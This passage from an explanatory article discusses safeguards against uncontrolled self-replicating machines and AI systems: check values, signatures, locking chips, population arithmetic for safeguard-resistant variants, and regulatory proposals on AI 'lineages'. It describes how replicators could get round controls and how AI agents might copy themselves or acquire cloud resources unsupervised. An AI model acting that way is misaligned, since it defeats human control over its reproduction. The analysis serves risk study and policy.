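By comparison, storing each bit three times would still leave an error in about one in 120 copies of the lunar factory's description. Adding the check would catch practically all of these errors. It would also prevent the machines from evolving through random changes to their descriptions, so it suits maker-replicators but not evo-replicators.

The tiny chance of failure applies only to random corruption. Anyone who deliberately alters the description can calculate a new check value to match. A digital signature prevents this, because machines can verify it but only people who hold a secret key can create it. Even a signature gives no protection if the part that verifies it breaks and accepts everything.

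The check also doesn't cover changes outside the description. A robot's controller can learn, and its offspring may inherit what it learned if the robot copies its memory. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) gives a current example from AI, a system called Continual Harness, in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory while it runs. Hardware matters too, because a circuit like the one Adrian Thompson evolved may depend on the individual chip it runs on.

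Combining the safeguards would remove some of these weaknesses. People could make a chip that verifies the signature, counts the copies and contains the only lock on the assembly line. An error in the description could not then alter the lock, because the machines would not build it. The machines could still reuse chips from other machines, unless each chip stopped working when removed.

### Why control has to be almost perfect

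Safeguards also select for variants that can get round them, because those variants can multiply while the others cannot. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics in the same way. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry therefore conclude that human control over the reproduction of AI systems must be centralised, absolute and complete, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research.

The danger of a gap depends on the number of machines. Suppose each feral machine makes four copies and then wears out, and people destroy 90% of the copies. On average, 0.4 copies survive per parent, so the population dies out. But a resistant variant that loses only half its copies leaves two survivors per parent and doubles every generation.

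If one copy in a million is resistant, a population of 1,000 machines will probably die out before a resistant one appears. It would make about 6,700 copies in that time, with a 0.7% chance that any of them is resistant. A billion programs under the same conditions would make about 6.7 billion copies, including about 6,700 resistant ones. An imperfect response could therefore be enough for a small outbreak of large robots, if people acted early. They would have much less room for error with software or microscopic machines.

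### The price of keeping machines dependent

Each of these safeguards makes the machines less independent. Requiring approval or broadcast instructions removes information closure, requiring vitamin parts removes matter closure, and building the machines at a central site means they no longer reproduce themselves. Yet people would want self-replicating machines mainly for places where help is hard to send. The more a lunar factory relies on Earth for chips, the more has to be shipped to it as it grows.

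Distance affects some safeguards more than others. A radio signal takes up to about 22 minutes to reach Mars, which rules out steering a robot around obstacles from Earth but hardly matters for approving one copy a year. The problem with remote approval is that inspectors may have to rely on measurements from the machine itself.

Safeguards can also put careful owners at a disadvantage unless a rule requires everyone to use them. If inspections lengthen the doubling time from 12 months to 13.2, an owner who skips them will have about 3.5 times as many machines after 20 years as owners who inspect, and may outcompete them.

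The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, published voluntary guidelines under which artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. The guidelines also discourage evolution within self-replicating manufacturing systems. In his 2000 study of gray goo, Robert Freitas went further and called for an international moratorium on building artificial life as non-biological hardware, by which he meant replicators that forage on their own. He exempted software simulations.

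Rules for AI approach the matter less directly. Rana and Singh observe that many frameworks, among which they cite the European Union's AI Act, concentrate on a system's intended use, capability, transparency and human oversight. Those frameworks do not by themselves identify the point at which a single system becomes a population of variants that persist and undergo selection. Rana and Singh would have regulators ask, "Can this system become a lineage?" They propose assessing five properties:

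- whether the system can copy itself or start new instances;
- whether changes to its prompts, memory, code or tools persist in later versions;
- how it can vary, for example by rewriting or merging parts of itself;
- what selects among the variants, such as test scores, sales or survival;
- which outside resources it can reach, including computers, robots and institutions.

Developers of high-impact systems would also have to keep records of each variant's ancestry. They would have to prevent systems from acquiring cloud computers or deploying themselves without supervision, and every variant would need a revocable signature. The questions about copying, inheritance, variation, selection and resources would apply equally to a robot factory. However, revoking a signature stops a machine only if it still checks whether its signature is valid.

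Müller and colleagues want regulation now. They invoke the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty should not delay action against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that excessive caution can also do harm, and cites opposition to nuclear power and genetically modified crops. But Boudry endorses the most important rule they propose, a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents into the wild.
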